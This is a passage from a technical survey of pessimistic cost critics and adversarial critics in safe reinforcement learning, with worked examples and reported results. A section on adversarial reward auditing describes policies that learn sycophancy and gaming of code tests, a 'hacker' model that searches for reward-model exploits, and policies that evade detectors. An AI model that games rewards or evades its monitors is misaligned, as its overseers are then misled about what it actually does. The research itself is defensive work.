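The actor maximises only the first critic, so that critic's estimate for the chosen action tends to be too high. The second critic is less biased, and where its estimate is even higher, taking the minimum of the two keeps the first critic's estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that the minimum may be too low. The policy avoids undervalued actions, so errors in their values spread less.

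A cost critic needs the higher estimate instead, because the lower of −Q₁ and −Q₂ is minus the higher of Q₁ and Q₂:

y = c + γ max(Q̄ᶜ₁(s′, a′), Q̄ᶜ₂(s′, a′))

In the earlier example, ten actions all truly cost 1.0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first critic's lowest estimate averages 0.23, but the higher of the two critics' estimates for that same action averages 1.02. The table also gives the long-run estimate for the earlier task whose true discounted total is 10.

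| Target for the cost critic | Estimate for the chosen action | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| Higher of two, independent errors | 1.02 | 10.2 |
| Higher of two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| Higher of two, policy ignores cost | 1.28 | 12.5 |

The maximum almost exactly cancels the selection bias when errors are independent, but only partly when they are correlated. When λ is zero, the policy ignores cost, so there is no selection bias to cancel and the maximum overestimates cost.

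In practice, cost critics learn from the same records, so their errors are correlated. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* tested using the higher of two critics' cost estimates on two Safety Gym navigation tasks. This reduced underestimation but did not eliminate it, which the paper attributes to the remaining correlation between the networks.

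### An ensemble's upper bound

Taking the higher of two estimates also raises the estimated cost more when the critics' errors vary more. In the last row of the table, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the increase is 0.28. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the increase would be only 0.06. The policy therefore favors actions whose costs the critics estimate more accurately.

Wu and colleagues make this surcharge adjustable. They train several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and combine their estimates into an upper bound:

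Q_upper(s, a) = m(s, a) + k × s.d.(s, a)

Here m is the average of the critics' estimates, s.d. is their standard deviation, and k sets how pessimistic the bound is. The bound replaces the ordinary cost estimate in the updates to both the actor and the multiplier.

To measure the bias, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 episodes at points during training and compared the average discounted cost with the estimate. On two example tasks, SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost. On the same tasks with k = 2, the ensemble's bound was an approximate upper bound on the measured cost, and the policy kept to the limit much better.

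The actor also selects for a low bound, so k has to allow for that selection. With four critics and independent errors in the ten-action example, the averages are roughly:

| k | Bound for an action chosen in advance | Bound for the action where it is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.18 |

A value of k that makes the bound too high for most actions can still leave it too low for the action the policy picks. Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 on nearly every task. That would be too small here, but their actor does not find the exact minimum over ten independent errors, so it can use a smaller k.

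The full algorithm, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), adds a correction to the multiplier. The experiments used Safety Gym tasks, where a robot presses buttons or pushes a box among obstacles, and simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit of half what an unconstrained policy reached. They compared CAL with three algorithms that also reuse old data and five that learn only from fresh data, with six runs per task.

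CAL clearly outperformed the three data-reusing algorithms when data were limited. It matched the best of the other five in reward and constraint satisfaction with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. One of those five, IPO, earned more reward on several Safety Gym tasks but did worse on the speed-limited ones, and none of the five met the limit on every task. CAL updated its networks more often per step than the baselines did by default. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues gave the baselines more updates, which raised their rewards but did not make them safer.

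Removing the pessimism (k = 0) significantly increased violations, and on two of the button tasks the policy never settled within its limit. Larger ensembles generally lowered the cost, but only slightly on the easier tasks.

CAL also ran on a live advertising platform, where it placed bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 (in normalised units) and missed 17.3 per cent of the targets, while the best of four competing methods brought in 96 and missed 19.5 per cent. Pessimism did not reduce payments here.

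### Shared blind spots

An ensemble's bound depends on how much its critics' estimates differ, so it may not cover errors that the critics share. For example, a delivery robot might have four cost critics, use k = 2, and reject any route with an estimated cost above 0.5.

| Route | True cost | The four estimates | Average | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.40 | 0.38, 0.40, 0.40, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
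| Wet tiles | 1.00 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Glass door | 1.00 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The average of the four critics' estimates ranks the wet tiles as safer than the carpet. But the training data contain few wet floors, so the critics disagree about the tiles, which raises the bound to 0.89. The robot therefore rejects the tiles, even though three of the four critics rated them safer than the carpet.

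The glass door is invisible to the camera. All four critics have learned that a clear view means a clear path, so their estimates agree and the bound is 0.13. Raising k does not help, because the estimates for the door and the carpet have the same spread and the door's bound always stays 0.30 below the carpet's. The robot would reject the door only if k were above 28, but the carpet's bound would then be 0.80 and the robot would reject the carpet too.

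Pessimism can even steer a policy towards an error that all the critics share. If a robot avoids the tiles because its critics' estimates differ there, it becomes more likely to try the door, where the estimates agree but are wrong. Shared errors are likely when the critics have the same architecture and training data, as they do in CAL. On one of the button tasks, Wu and colleagues found that the bound did not exceed the measured cost early in training, which they attribute to the task's sparse costs being harder to learn.

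### Raising the estimate for the policy's own actions

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* uses a different warning sign, a change in how often the policy takes an action. The method, CSC, needs only one critic. It adapts conservative Q-learning, which produces low reward estimates for policies trained on fixed data, by reversing the sign of one term. The critic minimises this loss:

α(E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_π[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

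The squared error is standard, and the term weighted by α pushes cost estimates up for actions the current policy takes and down for actions in the data.

To see the combined effect, give every action in a state its own adjustable estimate. Let μ(a) be the action's share of the data and π(a) its probability under the current policy. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives:

Q(a) = y(a) + α(π(a)/μ(a) − 1)

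The CSC experiments set α to 0.5. With that value, suppose two actions both have a target of 0.20. If the policy takes the fast action 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent in the data, that action's estimate rises by 0.5 to 0.70. The policy takes the slow action 40 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the data, so that action's estimate falls to about −0.01.

The estimate is therefore not an upper bound for every action. But its average over the policy's choices always rises, by α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy's action probabilities and those in the data. In this example, the rise is 0.21. The extra term works like the earlier penalty for leaving a reference policy, except that it enters through the cost estimate.

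CSC's added term can also raise the estimated cost of going through the glass door. If 1 per cent of the data go through the door and the policy now does so half the time, the formula adds 24.5 to the estimate, which CSC caps at 1. This doesn't depend on a difference between two critics' estimates. But the term would add nothing if the policy used the door no more often than the data did.

CSC uses the critic in the policy's update and again when the policy acts. It draws an action and accepts it only if the estimated chance of failure is at most:

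τ = (1 − γ)(d − F)

Here d is the permitted chance of failure and F is the failure rate in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F is above d, the threshold is negative and no action with a positive estimate can pass. The algorithm draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is above the threshold.

This last step brings back some of the selection bias that the loss is meant to offset. The lowest of 100 independent, normally distributed errors averages 2.5 standard deviations below zero. The actual effect is smaller because similar actions share much of their error, but the screen still favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates.

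The experiments covered five simulated tasks: steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block with the arm without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs without falling. They compared CSC with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), and a safety critic built from an ensemble of 20 networks. CSC reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures, but much later than CSC.

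Failures still occurred when the permitted chance of failure was set to zero, because the critic must be trained on some failures before it can predict them. Changing α from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference to performance, which is surprising if the extra term causes most of the improvement. This is possibly because CSC keeps each new policy close to the last, with a KL divergence of at most 0.01. For small changes, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so if all the data came from the previous policy, α = 0.5 would raise the average estimate by only about 0.01. In that case, much of the improvement may come from screening actions.

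### Remembering where the costs were

A policy's past accidents show more directly where its cost estimates should be high. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* first measured how far two standard algorithms underestimate cost: CPO and a multiplier method with Stooke and colleagues' damping terms. The critics' estimates were consistently and significantly lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes in several environments.

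The paper's method, MICE, stores the states where the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes a remembered cost:

m = √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ))

Here l is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. If all ten neighbours are at distance 0.03, the remembered cost is about 2.3. At distance 0.1 it is 0.95, and at distance 1 it is 0.1. MICE then rescales these values and adds them to the critic's target:

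y = c + βm + γQ̄ᶜ(s′, a′)

The weight β changes with the critic's error. Writing e for the estimate minus the measured discounted cost, and α for the critic's step size, the update is:

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αe/m))

The surcharge grows when the critic's estimate is too low and shrinks when it is too high. For example, without the factor γⁿ, suppose that β = 1, α = 0.1 and m = 0.5. If the critic estimates 0.6 and the measured cost is 1.0, then e is −0.4 and β rises to 1.08. If the estimate is 0.4 too high, β falls to 0.92.

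The factor γⁿ, where n is the number of updates, shrinks the added cost over time so that the critic can converge to the correct value. With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.007 by the 500th update. The rule would therefore provide very little correction if the policy found a new error in the critic late in training.

The tests used four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with a budget of 25 and six runs of 10 million steps each. MICE had significantly fewer violations than the four main baselines, with similar or higher returns. On the running tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout training. Two of the baselines, Sauté and Simmer, are designed to avoid all violations. MICE was as safe as they were on these tasks and had higher returns. On one running task, the damped multiplier method had higher returns than MICE, but only by exceeding the budget.

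The paper also replaced the remembered cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Adding the same amount everywhere raises the policy's estimated cost without changing which action has the lowest estimate, so it gives the policy no information about where the hazards are. The remembered cost does single out particular places, but only those where the policy has already had accidents, so it would not help with the glass door until the robot had walked into it.

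### Rare disasters and unknown costs

Some algorithms guard against high costs that arise by chance, rather than against uncertainty in the cost estimator. WCSAC, one of the methods Wu and colleagues used for comparison in their tests, limits the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes. A policy that incurs a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest meets an expected-cost budget of 25, but its average over the worst tenth is 250.

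Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Well-trained critics would all estimate the expected cost at 25, so an ensemble's disagreement would add nothing to the estimate. Estimating the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes would reveal the danger, but a critic has to learn that estimate too, and the policy can exploit its errors. If the critic reports half of every cost, its estimate for the worst tenth is 125 instead of 250. Wu and colleagues found WCSAC's learned estimate of the variance less stable than the spread of an ensemble, and suggest this as one reason for WCSAC's weaker results. A designer who cares about both rare disasters and estimation errors needs a safeguard for each.

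### Training on fixed data

Pessimism matters more when the policy has to learn from a fixed dataset, as it might when controlling a car or a factory. The policy cannot try an action and discover that the estimate was wrong, so errors in either direction stay uncorrected. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a pessimistic cost critic with a penalty for departing from the actions in the dataset. Its method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from noise, to imitate those actions. It then trains a simpler and faster policy with a penalty on its KL divergence from the diffusion model. When the updates for reward and cost conflict, DRCORL removes the conflicting part of each before combining them.

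They prove a limit on the new policy's true cost C(π) in terms of the cost C(π_data) of the policy that collected the data:

C(π) ≤ C(π_data) + (c_max + γA)√(2D)/(1 − γ)²

D is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two policies in both directions, c_max is the highest cost of a single step, and A measures how much more the data policy's actions would cost than the new policy's in the worst state. The limit starts from the data policy's cost, so staying close to that policy does not guarantee a low cost if the data come from a reckless driver.

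The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, A = 0 and D = 0.01, the added term is about 1,414, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Reducing the added term to 1 would require a divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Guo and colleagues report that DRCORL consistently met its cost limits on a standard benchmark, so the method does much better in practice than the bound guarantees.

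### Whether pessimism stops learning

An estimator that overestimates cost can leave part of the budget unused. If the multiplier uses an estimate that is 5 too high, a policy with a budget of 25 settles at a true cost of 20 and gives up the reward it could have earned with the remaining 5. The error can also persist, because the policy never visits the states that would correct it. Wu and colleagues saw the first effect when they raised k, which lowered costs but could also limit reward.

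If the estimator overstates cost enough, the policy cannot act at all. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* warns in its appendix that a large enough α would leave no action below the threshold, so the robot would keep drawing actions forever. The limit of 100 draws prevents this, but the robot then sometimes takes a rejected action, mostly early in training, when the critic is least reliable.

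CAL reduces the waste by letting its pessimism shrink as data accumulate. It replaces the multiplier in the actor's update with:

λ′ = max(0, λ + κ(Q_upper − d))

Here κ is a positive constant and Q_upper is averaged over states and actions. With λ = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and a budget of 25, a bound of 27 immediately raises the weight on cost to 0.7, and a bound of 22 lowers it to 0.2. The policy's cost therefore oscillates less around the limit, and the policy collects more data from the same region. As the critics come to agree in that region, the margin added for their disagreement shrinks and the policy can use more of its budget. In the experiments, the ensemble's spread fell towards zero and the bound moved gradually towards the measured cost.

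This answers the objection for behaviour close to what the policy already does. Wu and colleagues' stability proof also covers only the neighbourhood of a local optimum. Training may never reach a better policy on the far side of an uncertain region, because it collects no data from that region to lower the bound. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how harmful exploring the region would be, which the critics cannot predict.

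Setting the multiplier from measured costs, as Safe SLAC does, lets the policy use its whole budget even if every cost estimate is too high, provided that the overestimates do not distort the ranking of actions too much.

### What the guarantees assume about the data

The convergence theorem for MICE assumes a finite table of states and actions, and that training tries every entry infinitely often. The second assumption conflicts with the purpose of the method, because a policy that avoids danger stops trying the dangerous entries. The proof also requires the remembered cost to fade to zero.

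CSC and MICE both come with a limit on the true cost of each updated policy, and both limits contain the term:

√(2δ)γA/(1 − γ)²

δ is the largest permitted KL divergence between successive policies, and A is now the size of the largest expected cost advantage in any state. Both sets of experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the term about 1,400 × A. Even if A is only 0.1, the term adds 140 to a budget of 25 in MICE, or to a probability of failure in CSC, which is at most 1.

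CSC can offset the term if its critic overestimates the cost advantage by more than about 14 × A on average. At A's worst possible value of 2, the overestimate would have to exceed 28, which is impossible because CSC's estimates of the chance of failure cannot exceed 1. The limit is informative only when the new policy's actions barely change the risk in any state. The experiments are better evidence for both methods than these theorems are.

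CAL comes with no proof that its bound lies above the true cost. Wu and colleagues interpret the spread of the critics' estimates as a measure of the uncertainty left by the data, and they support the bound with measurements. Those measurements apply to the policies they trained, so a policy that reaches a new kind of state needs a new check.

In all the simulated tasks, the environment supplied the correct cost at every step, so the critics only had to learn how costs add up over time. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* notes that real costs may be noisy and suggests storing states with a high expected future cost instead of relying on single readings. This averages out random noise but not a consistent error. If a learned cost model scores harmful technical answers as harmless, all the critics in the ensemble trained on its scores will predict a low cost for them. To err on the side of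 high cost in such cases, the designer would need several cost models trained on different labels, or a penalty for answers unlike the labelled ones.

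## Critics trained as the policy's adversary

An ensemble raises a cost estimate only where its critics happen to disagree, whereas adversarial methods search for disagreement or errors. The term "adversarial" covers two procedures. The first uses a fixed set of records and selects, from all the cost functions that fit them, the one that is worst for the current policy. The second adds new records by having one model search for outputs that the estimator misjudges while another learns to recognise them. Selecting the worst fit protects against gaps in the data but relies on the recorded costs being correct. Training on exploits can also correct wrong scores if the exploits are labelled correctly.

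### The worst cost that fits the data

Suppose a delivery robot has only ever used a corridor, at a cost of 0.2. It could also take a ramp, which does not appear in its records. Two cost functions fit the records equally well:

| Route | Recorded cost | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ramp | none | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training may produce either function, and if it produces A, the policy moves to the ramp. An adversarial critic uses whichever function gives the current policy the higher cost. If the policy takes the ramp half the time, its cost is 0.15 under A and 0.55 under B, so the critic uses B and the policy returns to the corridor. If the ramp's true cost is 0.1, the robot has given up a better route.

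Adversarial training can select only functions that the critic can express. An adversarial critic would therefore also miss the glass door from the earlier example, because every function of the camera image that fits the records of open paths gives the door the same low cost as an open path.

### A game between the policy and its critic

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for rewards. Their algorithm, ATAC, learns from a fixed dataset. For a policy π and a critic f, it uses two quantities:

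L(π, f) = E_data[f(s, π) − f(s, a)]

B(π, f) = E_data[(f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a))²]

E_data is an average over the records, and f(s, π) is the critic's average value for the actions that π would take in state s. L is therefore the policy's estimated advantage over the actions in the data. (Tf)(s, a) is the reward for the step plus γ times the expected value of f(s′, π) at the next state s′. A correct critic equals Tf everywhere, and the Bellman error B measures how far f is from Tf on the data.

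For each policy π, the critic f_π minimises L(π, f) + βB(π, f), where β ≥ 0. The policy maximises L(π, f_π), accounting for the critic's response. This is a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the critic follows. Minimising L pushes the critic to rate the policy below the data, while the B term keeps the critic consistent with the recorded rewards. For a cost critic, the sign of L is reversed. The conservative safety critic (CSC) described earlier has the same reversed term in its loss.

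In the idealised game, the best policy earns at least as much as the policy that collected the data, whatever the value of β. The proof has three steps:

1. The true value function of π has no Bellman error. Its L equals (1 − γ)(R(π) − R_data), where R_data is the return of the data policy.
2. The critic minimises L + βB, so its total is no higher than the true function's. B is never negative, so L(π, f_π) ≤ (1 − γ)(R(π) − R_data).
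3. For the data policy itself, L is zero whatever the critic. The best policy therefore has an L of at least zero, and by step 2 its true return is at least R_data.

The proof assumes that the critic's class contains the true value function of every candidate policy, and that the data policy is one of the candidates. With N records, the possible shortfall against the data policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if β grows no faster than √N and the policy's optimisation error also vanishes. The possible shortfall against the best policy that the data cover shrinks only as 1/N^(1/3), even with a well-chosen β, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

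Cheng and colleagues compared ATAC with a version that uses absolute pessimism, in which the critic minimises the policy's own estimated return and not its advantage over the data. The table gives median scores over ten runs on five of the 24 benchmark datasets:

| Dataset | Data policy | Absolute pessimism | ATAC, final policy | ATAC, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 94.8 | 85.6 | 102.8 |
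| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 46.5 | 111.9 | 112.6 |
| Walker2d, medium replay | 14.8 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 61.7 | 53.1 | 79.3 |

On one Hopper dataset, ATAC beat the data policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only over a narrow range. On the datasets of human demonstrations, neither ATAC nor any of the algorithms it was compared with matched the demonstrators, possibly because no policy in the candidate class could reproduce their behavior, which would violate the theorem's second assumption. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose β for each dataset by running the policies in the simulator.

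### A pessimistic critic for the policy and a neutral one for the multiplier

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to cost budgets. Their algorithm, PDCA, trains a reward critic f and a cost critic g to minimise:

- reward critic: 2W(π, f) + L(π, f)
- cost critic: 2W(π, g) − L(π, g)

The opposite signs push the reward estimate down and the cost estimate up on the actions that the policy favours. W is a weighted Bellman error:

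W(π, f) = max_w |E_data[w(s, a)(f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a))]|

For the cost critic, T uses the cost of the step in place of the reward. Taking the maximum over a class of weight functions w stops errors from cancelling. If a critic is 0.3 too high on half the records and 0.3 too low on the rest, the unweighted average error is zero. Weights of 2 on the first half and 0 on the second make the weighted average 0.3.

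PDCA trains a third estimator, with no pessimistic term, to set the multiplier λ, because a deliberately high estimate could raise λ even when the policy is within budget. It sets λ to a fixed maximum when this third estimate exceeds the budget and to zero otherwise.

Hong and colleagues prove that the final policy exceeds the budget by at most a small error ε and comes within ε of the best possible reward, up to constant factors. A slightly stricter budget during training removes the excess. The theorem assumes that:

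- the critics' class contains the true reward and cost value functions of every candidate policy;
- some policy meets the budget with a known margin, φ/(1 − γ);
- the data cover every candidate policy;
- the class of weights is bounded and includes the correct weights for the best policy.

Coverage is the hardest of these to satisfy. Hong and colleagues measure it by the average squared ratio of how often a policy visits a state and action to how often that pair appears in the data. This equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. It is 10,000 for the rare answer style in the earlier example and infinite for behaviour that never appears in the data. The number of records required is proportional to this coverage number and to 1/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²). With γ = 0.99, φ = 0.1 and ε = 1, on a scale where the largest possible cost is 100, the second factor alone is 10¹⁰.

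The experiments used far less data. On four simulated control tasks, each with 3,000 recorded episodes, PDCA did better than an earlier algorithm, COptiDICE, on one task and about as well on two. On the fourth, which involved a four-legged robot, the rewards were similar but COptiDICE tended to break the cost limit. On a second benchmark, a transformer-based method without comparable guarantees generally did best. The episodes for the control tasks came from policies mostly trained with a cost penalty, so the data already contained fairly cautious behaviour.

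### Improving on a reference policy

Requiring data on every candidate policy is especially awkward for safety, because it means having records of the dangerous ones. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace the requirement to the multiplier, whose updates need an accurate cost for every policy that training passes through. Their algorithm, WSAC, keeps the weighted Bellman error but fixes λ in advance. The policy maximises:

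L(π, f) − λ max(0, L(π, g))

The objective penalizes the policy only if the cost critic g rates it as more costly than the data policy, and doesn't reward it for being safer. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The data policy scores zero on this objective, so the best policy scores at least zero. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its reward advantage over the data policy, which is at most 1. Since the penalty is λ times the estimated extra cost, that extra cost is at most 1/λ, and because g is pessimistic, the same bound holds for the true extra cost. With λ = 100, the policy can incur at most 0.01 more cost per step than the data policy, or about 10 more unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

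That result assumes unlimited data. In the finite-data theorem, the allowance grows to 1/((1 − γ)λ), and there are added terms for sampling and optimisation error. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, the allowance is 1, the highest cost a single step can have, and λ would have to be 10,000 to bring it back to 0.01. The data need to cover only the reference policy, which any dataset does if the reference is the policy that produced it. But "safe improvement" here is relative to that policy, so the guarantee is weak if the policy is reckless, as with DRCORL's bound.

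Wei and colleagues tested WSAC on four simulated tasks with costs scaled so that the limit is 1:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 0.42 | 1.20 | 2 of 4 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 0.38 | 0.80 | 3 of 4 |
| BCQL with a multiplier | 0.51 | 1.12 | 1 of 4 |
| BEARL with a multiplier | 0.52 | 1.43 | 1 of 4 |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 1.63 | 2 of 4 |
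| COptiDICE | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0 of 4 |
| WSAC | 0.41 | 0.51 | 4 of 4 |

WSAC was the only method to stay within the cost limit on every task. Two methods met the limit on average, and WSAC earned the higher average reward of the two, although three methods that exceeded the limit earned more. WSAC incurred about half the permitted cost. On a task where a robot pushes a box, plain imitation also stayed within the limit and earned a reward of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for WSAC.

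### Training on the exploits a policy finds

ATAC, PDCA and WSAC all treat the recorded rewards and costs as correct, so they repeat any mistake in a cost model's scores, as an ensemble does. Finding such mistakes requires new outputs, judged by something other than that cost model.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use two models, a "hacker" and an "auditor". The hacker is a language model that searches for answers that a frozen reward model scores too highly. The auditor is a small classifier that learns to distinguish those answers from good ones. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which that model computes its score.

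The auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring answer from the hacker may simply be good. For each prompt, the method has an answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. It compares the direction in which activations change from the rejected answer to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected answer to the hacker's. It treats the hacker's answer as an exploit if it scores well above the preferred answer and the two directions differ. Suppose the rejected, preferred and hacker's answers score 1, 3 and 5. The method divides the hacker's lead over the preferred answer by the gap between the other two, which gives (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. It then multiplies this by one minus the alignment of the two directions. An alignment of 0.9 gives 0.1, which suggests a better answer of the same kind, while 0.2 gives 0.8, which suggests an exploit.

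After this stage, the auditor stays frozen while a new policy trains on the reward multiplied by a power of the auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine. On 1,000 high-scoring answers, half of them exploits, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these confidences leaves a typical genuine answer with 79 per cent of its reward and a typical exploit with 4 per cent.

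The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested, were:

| Measure | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Gaming of code tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Code passing held-out tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

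For the "retrained" column, Beigi and colleagues added the hacker's answers to the reward model's training data and used no auditor. This produced 79 per cent of the auditor's reduction in sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) and 64 per cent of its reduction in code gaming. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding the exploits. They attribute the rest to the auditor checking continuously, whereas retraining repairs the reward model only once. This explanation is doubtful, because the auditor is frozen too, and the retrained reward model also scores every answer. The auditor may do better because its input contains information that a single score discards.

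The auditor missed 5 to 9 per cent of exploits, depending on the task. A policy can concentrate on the exploits the auditor misses, and code gaming stayed well above its level before reward training.

An auditor needs a different formula when used with a cost model, because multiplying a suspicious answer's cost by a small number would make the answer look safer. One option is to move the estimate towards the maximum cost as the auditor's confidence in the answer falls. If the estimate is 0.1, the maximum is 1 and confidence is squared as before, the cost would rise to 0.96 for a typical exploit and 0.29 for a typical genuine answer. Beigi and colleagues tested only rewards, so it is unknown how well this would keep a policy within its cost budget.

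### A critic that trains alongside the policy

A frozen auditor cannot learn from exploits that the new policy discovers. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) keep training the critic throughout. Their method, RARO, teaches a language model to reason from questions with expert answers. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and tries to pick the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer, and a smaller one for a tie. Labeling the critic's training data takes no extra work, because the training program records which answer came from the expert.

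Two of the tasks have an automatic check of correctness, which the researchers withheld from RARO and used for comparison:

| Task and model size | Imitating expert answers | RARO | Training with the true check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

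The learned critic nearly matched the true check on the puzzles, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In mathematics, where checking can mean solving the problem again, it fell about 9 points short at both sizes. The policy's true accuracy improved, so it did more than fool the critic. But Cai and colleagues do not report the gap between the critic's verdicts and correctness over training, which would show how much exploitation remained.

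The policy and the critic are the same network given different instructions, so each policy update also changes the critic. In the smaller mathematics experiment, accuracy was 41.3 per cent with the shared network and 39.4 per cent with separate networks. The uncertainty on each figure is about 1.9 points, so the difference is little evidence of whether sharing a network helps or hurts accuracy.

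RARO's labels record who wrote an answer, not whether it is harmful, so the critic can penalise a harmless answer for being unlike the expert's. Using RARO to limit harm would also require a set of safe demonstrations.

### Testing against a new opponent

A critic that performs well against the policy it trained with may have learned only that policy's patterns. A stricter test freezes the finished critic, trains a new policy against it from scratch and measures how often the new policy evades it. If a detector misses 10 per cent of the original policy's outputs but 60 per cent of the new policy's, the lower miss rate was specific to the original policy.

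In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) include such re-attacks when they evaluate detectors for state-run propaganda accounts. They trained simulated accounts and detectors against each other in ten separate games, ranked the resulting accounts by how often the detectors missed them, and trained a final detector on all of them, from easiest to hardest to detect. The data came from 20 campaigns that Twitter had taken down.

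The final detector missed 65 per cent fewer adaptive accounts than a detector trained only on the archived campaigns, with a similar rate of false alarms. On real campaigns by governments absent from its training data, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of accounts caught, was 0.81, compared with 0.62. The second result is better evidence of how the detector would perform against new opponents, because those campaigns were not designed for the experiment. But an operator who studied the finished detector could evade it more often than campaigns that never encountered it.

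### Cycles and instability

Two models that train against each other may never converge. Suppose a policy has two exploits. The estimator learns to penalise the first, so the policy switches to the second. The estimator then trains only on the second and stops penalising the first, so the policy can switch back and the cycle repeats.

Gradient steps can also carry both models away from the solution. For example, a policy might adjust x to lower the product xy while a critic adjusts y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither would move. If they start anywhere else and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, so after 1,000 rounds they are about 145 times as far away as at the start.

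*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards a policy for actions that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as an expert's. Training should end with the policy identical to the expert and the discriminator giving every action a 50 per cent chance of being the expert's. Luo and colleagues prove that GAIL does not converge to this state, even with unlimited data, because it includes a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. Once the discriminator gives every action 50 per cent, only this bonus still affects the policy, and it pushes the policy towards choosing all actions equally often.

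The resulting error can be small. For example, if the expert faces a single decision and picks one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, the bonus has a weight of 0.1, and the discriminator is always fully trained, the policy settles at about 76 per cent for the first action. Luo and colleagues add a correction to the training objective that makes the desired state a resting point. They prove that training converges to it from nearby starting points, but only in a simplified one-step setting. On five simulated robot tasks, the correction sped up training and reduced the oscillations.

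Keeping old examples addresses the forgetting more directly. The auditor, RARO's critic and Tian and Rizoiu's detectors all train partly on outputs from earlier opponents. Without these outputs, RARO's accuracy in the smaller mathematics experiment fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, about what imitation alone achieved. ATAC instead has the policy learn more slowly than the critic, at a thousandth of its learning rate. It also trains two critics but uses only one to train the policy, because a policy trained on the lower of the two estimates oscillated between the critics when β was small.

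### Weak critics and excessive caution

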